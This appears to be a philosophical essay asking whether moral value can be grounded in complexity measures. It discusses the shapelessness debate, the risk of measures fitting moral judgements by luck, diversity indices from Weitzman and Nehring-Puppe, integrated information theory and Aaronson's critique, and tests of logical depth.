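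Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, distinguishes a weak version of the shapelessness thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, no non-moral description is part of the meaning of "good". A complexity theorist can accept this, since water is H₂O even though H₂O wasn't part of the meaning of "water". On the strong version, nothing non-moral unites the good things, however thoroughly we investigate them. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. The boldest conclusion he has seen anyone explicitly defend is that the strong version may be true for all we know.

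In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Väyrynen quotes an indirect argument from Roberts (2011). If cruel acts shared a non-moral pattern, an outsider could learn to pick them out without entering into the evaluations that lead us to call them cruel, which Roberts finds implausible. But the outsider might fail only because the pattern is hard to spot, as it is in the digits of π.

Väyrynen adds that many words with no moral content, including "horse", "red" and "painful", are just as hard to define in other terms. He concludes that shapelessness tells us little about morality in particular. This doesn't help someone who bases moral value on complexity, because they need "good" to be easier to define than those words.

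*Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, which Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith first published in 2000, opens with the example of a broken promise. We think breaking it was wrong, change our minds when we learn that doing so saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Non-moral information clearly guides our judgements. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains the three philosophers' argument from our ability to learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They think the best explanation of this ability is that the cases share a pattern, which may be a long list of alternatives. For example, if some games have feature F₁, some have F₂ and the rest have F₃, then all games have the feature of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

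Tsu, who defends shapelessness, replies that a pattern would have to be short and clear for us to learn it, and nobody has produced one even for "game". If we follow patterns that we can't state, somebody needs to explain how we do it. Another reply is that we may recognise new cases by comparing them with typical examples, without checking for a common feature.

Neither reply rules out a pattern. A brain is a finite physical object, so a program that simulated yours would sort cases exactly as you do, whether you use rules or typical examples. That program is a non-moral rule that matches your judgements, but it might be billions of bits long, it would include your mistakes, and it needn't have anything to do with complexity. "Relieves pain, or keeps a promise, or saves a reef" is the kind of pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow, but it isn't a complexity measure. The theorist therefore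 can't assume that a matching measure exists, and needs a test that could show there isn't one.

### How easily could a measure fit by luck?

Suppose a theorist makes ten choices while designing a measure, each with two options, such as a fine or a coarse description, and depth or its logarithm. These choices produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, candidate measures, though the theorist may not notice. We then list comparisons, such as whether it would be worse to lose a certain reef or a certain city. Imagine that none of the candidates is related to value, so each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing with us about each comparison.

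The chance that a given candidate gets ten comparisons right is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. On average, then, one of the 1,024 candidates will get a perfect score by luck. With thirty comparisons, the expected number is

1,024 / 2³⁰ = 1 / 2²⁰,

or about one in a million. Luck plays a much larger part if the theorist forgives a few errors, as this table shows:

| Number of comparisons | Useless candidates expected to get a perfect score | Useless candidates expected to make at most one error in ten |
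|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.000001 | 0.004 |

Real moral cases are far less independent than this. Suppose we rank a person above a dog, a dog above an ant, an ant above a clump of moss, and the moss above a bucket of sand. These five things give ten comparisons, but six of them follow from the other four. A random ordering of the five has a 1 in 120 chance of matching ours, so eight or nine of the 1,024 candidates would match all ten comparisons by luck.

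The judgements may also share a cause that has nothing to do with complexity. Ranking the same five things by how much DNA they share with us would match the judgements too. Adding a chimpanzee, a herring and a mushroom to the list would produce many more comparisons, but ranking by kinship with humans would probably match those as well. To learn whether complexity matters, we need cases in which it gives a different ranking from kinship, usefulness and the capacity to suffer.

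Luck is also less of a worry when the candidate measures resemble one another. If 1,000 of the 1,024 always gave the same rankings, the theorist would in effect have tried only about 25.

### Procedures for choosing

The simplest safeguard is to choose a measure for its scientific merits before looking at any moral cases, so that nobody can adjust it to fit those cases. But the theorist will already know roughly how most measures rank people and sand. Someone also has to decide which science to consult, since a chemist might choose the assembly index and a specialist in prediction might choose statistical complexity. Finally, a measure can be scientifically useful without being morally relevant, just as mass is essential to physics though nobody thinks heavier people matter more.

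A theorist could instead derive the measure from axioms. Shannon proved that only one formula, apart from the choice of units, meets a few modest requirements for a measure of uncertainty, such as that it should rise with the number of equally likely outcomes. A proof like this rules out convenient exceptions to the formula, because they would break an axiom. But we still have to judge whether the axioms are true of value. For example, the axiom "Adding structure never makes a thing worse" implausibly implies that giving a prisoner's misery more structure could never make it worse.

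Checking for consistency takes less moral judgement. Zenil argues that we cannot refute an ethical framework by a neutral standard, because we would have to judge it by some other framework, but that we can check whether following its principles leads to contradictions. This check is useful but easy to pass, since even an ethics based on maximising the amount of sand would be consistent.

People who build statistical models fit them to some of their data and test them on the rest. A moral theorist could do the same by adjusting a measure to agree with fifteen judgements and then testing it on fifteen more, preferably ones chosen by a critic. This guards against overfitting if the theorist uses the second set only once. A theorist who alters the measure after it fails and tests it again on the same judgements is fitting it to all thirty. The test also assumes that the judgements are right.

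The cases we set aside for testing should differ in kind from the ones we used for fitting. A measure that works for symphonies will probably work for string quartets, but testing it on quartets wouldn't show whether it works for pain. Michele Farisco raises a similar concern about consciousness on The Ethics Blog. Complex brain activity accompanies consciousness in healthy people, but a patient with a damaged brain and less complex activity isn't necessarily unconscious, and a doctor who assumed so might make a terrible decision.

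Finally, we can penalise a theory for each clause that its defenders add. It takes 10 bits to specify one of 1,024 measures and 10 bits to list ten fifty-fifty verdicts, so a theorist who picks a measure to fit ten verdicts does no better than listing them. If the same measure gets thirty such verdicts right, it saves 20 bits. We can judge a new clause in the same way. Suppose it takes 20 bits to state and corrects two errors out of thirty. There are 435 ways to choose two cases from thirty, so we could list the two exceptions in about 9 bits, which makes the clause worse than a list of exceptions.

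The penalty depends on the language we write the clause in. "Complexity has no value when it serves persecution" is short in English only because English has a word for persecution. A program that could recognise persecution would be very long, and its author would have to make many moral judgements.

### Measuring diversity

Economists have had to choose a measure of biological diversity, and some of them have been open about the judgements involved. In *On Diversity* (1992), Martin Weitzman started from the distances between species. His formula is

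D(S) = max over x in S of [D(S without x) + d(x, S without x)],

where S is a collection of species and the last term is the distance from species x to its nearest relative among the others. A single species has a fixed diversity. In words, we remove a species, add its distance from its nearest remaining relative to the diversity of what is left, and choose the species that makes the total largest.

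In a group made up of a crocodile, a crow and a lizard, the crocodile and the crow are the closest relatives. Their lineages separated roughly 250 million years ago, and the lizard's separated from both about 280 million years ago. If distance is time since separation, losing the lizard reduces the group's diversity by 280 units, while losing either of the others reduces it by 250. If distance is difference in shape and behaviour, losing the crow reduces diversity the most, because it differs most from the other two. The formula works with either distance, so someone has to decide which one matters.

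Weitzman didn't treat diversity as the only value. In *The Noah's Ark Problem* (1998), he proposed ranking conservation projects by

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C,

where D is a species' distinctiveness, U is the direct benefit we get from it, ΔP is the increase in its chance of survival and C is the cost. The guinea worm may be very distinctive, but U would be so negative that a project to save it would score below zero. Weitzman could reach this result without claiming that the worm lacked diversity, because he had included a separate term for everything else.

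Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe went further in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002) by making the valued attributes an explicit part of the measure. Each attribute A has a weight λ, and the diversity of a collection is the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has:

V(S) = Σ λ_A, for every A that some member of S has.

An attribute that several species share counts only once. Suppose we give a weight of 1 to each million years of evolution. The crocodile and the crow share 30 million years of ancestry after the lizard's lineage separated. They then evolved separately for 250 million years each, while the lizard did so for 280 million. The total weight is 30 + 250 + 250 + 280 = 810. Weitzman's formula gives the same total if a single species counts as 280. But a person who cares about flight can give it extra weight, which increases the crow's contribution.

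Nehring and Puppe show how to recover the weight of each attribute from a person's preferences among collections, including preferences about risky outcomes, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. The axioms determine how to add up the attributes, while the preferences determine how much each one is worth. A complexity theorist could be equally open by listing the kinds of structure that matter and giving each a weight. This would avoid hidden circularity, but the theorist would have to give up hope of using complexity to explain why those kinds of structure matter.

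### Measuring consciousness

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, holds that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of information, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. The theory measures this information with a number called Φ (phi), which is high if a system's parts strongly affect one another and the system can't be divided into nearly independent pieces.

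Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, explains a simple version. We divide a system into parts A and B, give A random inputs while holding B's inputs fixed, and calculate the entropy of B's outputs. This is the effective information from A to B. We then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A).

The system's Φ is the value for its weakest division, after an adjustment for the sizes of the parts. Two unconnected computers have a joint Φ of 0, because neither affects the other.

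Aaronson's counterexample is a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, an operation that engineers use to correct errors on compact discs. Every output depends on every input, so the system can't be divided into two parts that are only weakly connected. With a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain, though it would only do arithmetic. With his first matrix, however, all the divisions tied, which left Φ undefined. He solved this by repeating half of the rows, which made the system less integrated but gave it a definite and very large Φ.

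Tononi accepted the result. Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* reports that Tononi went further, saying that even a flat square grid of simple logic gates would be conscious. Tononi compared Aaronson's disbelief to people's old certainty that the Sun orbits the Earth, and argued that we should test a theory against facts, not intuitions. Aaronson answered that a few clear cases fix what we mean by a word. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, he argued, we would replace the thermometer. He thought we might learn something about hard cases, such as comas, fetuses and fish, from a theory that got the clear ones right.

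Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* is more sympathetic to Tononi on this point, since some of our best physical theories also make weird predictions. If a theory of consciousness fits the data and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps we should accept it despite such predictions. But Tononi and Aaronson disagreed about which data we can use. Tononi cited the cerebellum as evidence for his theory, because it has 69 billion neurons but seems to contribute almost nothing to our consciousness and seems badly connected for integrating information. Aaronson objected that if we can't rely on common sense to say that a grid is unconscious, we can't rely on it to say the same of the cerebellum. Even if we allow the cerebellum as evidence, it is weak, because critics have invented a trivial theory that makes the same prediction, according to *A Neuronal Noise Critique of Integrated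 Information Theory* (2021).

Tononi also started from axioms, which describe features he considers essential to experience, such as its unity. From these he drew up postulates about the physical systems that could support them. Aaronson was more confident that his toaster is unconscious than of any of the postulates, and he couldn't see how they led to Φ rather than some other quantity. He also wondered why Tononi was already on version 3.0 if the postulates determined the formula. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Aaronson published letters from Virgil Griffith, who had spent more than six years working on the theory. Griffith agreed that nobody had derived Φ from the axioms, and thought a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but could not be enough.

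Theories of consciousness are hard to test because we have no independent "consciousness-meter" to check their predictions against, as Aaronson notes in his slides for a 2019 talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*. Researchers can at least agree on a test before they see the results. This matters because Itay Yaron and colleagues found in 2022 that they could often predict from an experiment's methods alone which theory of consciousness it would support.

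In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published such a test in *Nature*. Supporters of integrated information theory and of a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, agreed on their predictions in advance. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers didn't find this. The rival theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, which was mostly missing. Each theory also got some predictions right. The experiment was a good model of fair testing, but it could not settle Aaronson's objection, because the researchers didn't calculate Φ for the participants' brains and there is no way to ask a grid what it feels.

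Simple systems have since become a bigger problem for Φ. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, studies rings of units that switch on and off, where each unit's next state depends only on its own state and those of its next two neighbours. Mayeux proves that Φ is more than 2.6 × 10⁷ for a ring of 20 units and more than 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for one of 40. In Aaronson's simple version, however, no such ring could have a Φ above 4 bits, because at most 2 bits pass each way between two arcs of the ring. Two versions of Φ can therefore give values for the same ring that differ by dozens of orders of magnitude.

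*Integrated information theory* (2026), a defence of the theory, responds that a higher Φ does not mean more consciousness. A grid of inactive gates never changes, so any experience it has never develops, and on this view its consciousness would be minimal however large the grid is. The grids would then cast doubt on the usefulness of Φ but not on the whole theory.

When a measure contradicts a firm judgement, people can revise the measure, as Aaronson recommends, revise the judgement, as Tononi did, or keep the measure and claim less for it. Revising the judgement is most reasonable when we can explain the mistake without relying on the measure. Someone who thought that fish couldn't suffer might change their mind after learning about fish nerves and behaviour, even if they had never heard of any theory of consciousness. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why we would be mistaken to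 prefer humanity to a warehouse of hashed data. Someone who bases moral value on complexity and dismisses that preference as a mere intuition can't cite our admiration for symphonies as evidence, because that is an intuition too.

### Testing logical depth

Before we can test logical depth as a measure of value, its defenders have to specify which version they mean. Vidal and Delahaye leave open five ways to distribute complexity and four points at which a person's history might begin. They also don't say whether value is proportional to depth or to its logarithm, or whether to allow programs slightly longer than the shortest. These choices give 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 versions, not counting the choice of universal machine. If the versions were independent and each had a 50% chance of getting any one comparison right, we would expect about one of them to get six comparisons right by luck, since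 80 / 2⁶ = 1.25. Depth currently fails this requirement, but its defenders could fix that by publishing one version and keeping to it.

Depth does better on scientific merit. Bennett gave it a precise definition and proved the slow growth law, and neither depends on any moral judgement. But he wanted a measure that would be high for living things and low for crystals and gases, so ranking a bird above a crystal doesn't count as a successful prediction. Vidal and Delahaye used further cases when they chose depth over other measures. Paintings, for example, helped them reject Chaisson's energy rate density. We therefore need to test depth on cases that played no part in choosing it.

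They don't derive depth from axioms about value, and it is hard to see which axioms would work. Perhaps random and repetitive things should score low, but they also score low on effective complexity, so this requirement wouldn't favor depth over that measure. The slow growth law does distinguish depth from many other measures. If value were depth, however, the law would imply that nothing of great value could appear quickly, yet an injection can end a patient's agony in minutes.

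Some of the clauses that Vidal and Delahaye include are worth adding. The imperative to promote whatever preserves and increases complexity takes one sentence and covers the climate, energy, libraries and locks. Their other additions mainly repair the individual cases that prompted them. For obsolete computers, they say that preserving a thing's function can make up for losing its structure. For blank canvases, they say that an artwork's complexity may lie in its relations to the world. For geniuses, they assume that all human lives have equal value.

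We could test depth on new cases, starting with the values that Vidal and Delahaye believe all societies share, such as the condemnation of murder, theft and lying. Depth gives a straightforward reason to condemn murder, which destroys a very deep object. Theft is more difficult, because a painting is as deep after it is stolen as it was before. Lying is difficult too, because a lie can have as much structure as the truth. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that people create and share less in a society of thieves and liars. That is probably true, but people there are also less happy, so a hedonist can explain the same judgements just as well. In cases where depth and its rivals disagree, such as the dying woman's pain and the kitchen porter's equal worth, depth gives the wrong answer.

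The theft example shows that we can sometimes test depth without calculating it, by finding two situations with the same depth and asking whether they are equally good. We could also test an estimate of depth, such as the time a computer takes to decompress a file. One group of people could choose thirty pairs of digital files, such as poems, photographs and scanned letters. A second group could say which file in each pair it would be worse to lose for ever, and a third could time the decompression of each file. Everyone would agree on the program and the pass mark in advance. The result would be impressive only if decompression time predicted the answers better than file size or the author's fame did. Vidal and Delahaye cite early attempts to approximate depth, but no test like this one. Even a good result would support only decompression time, which can miss most of an object's depth.

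We can't yet test depth on most of the choices we might want advice about. To use depth to decide whether to sacrifice a coral reef or an ancient city, a government would need to know which was deeper, and nobody knows how to estimate the depth of either.
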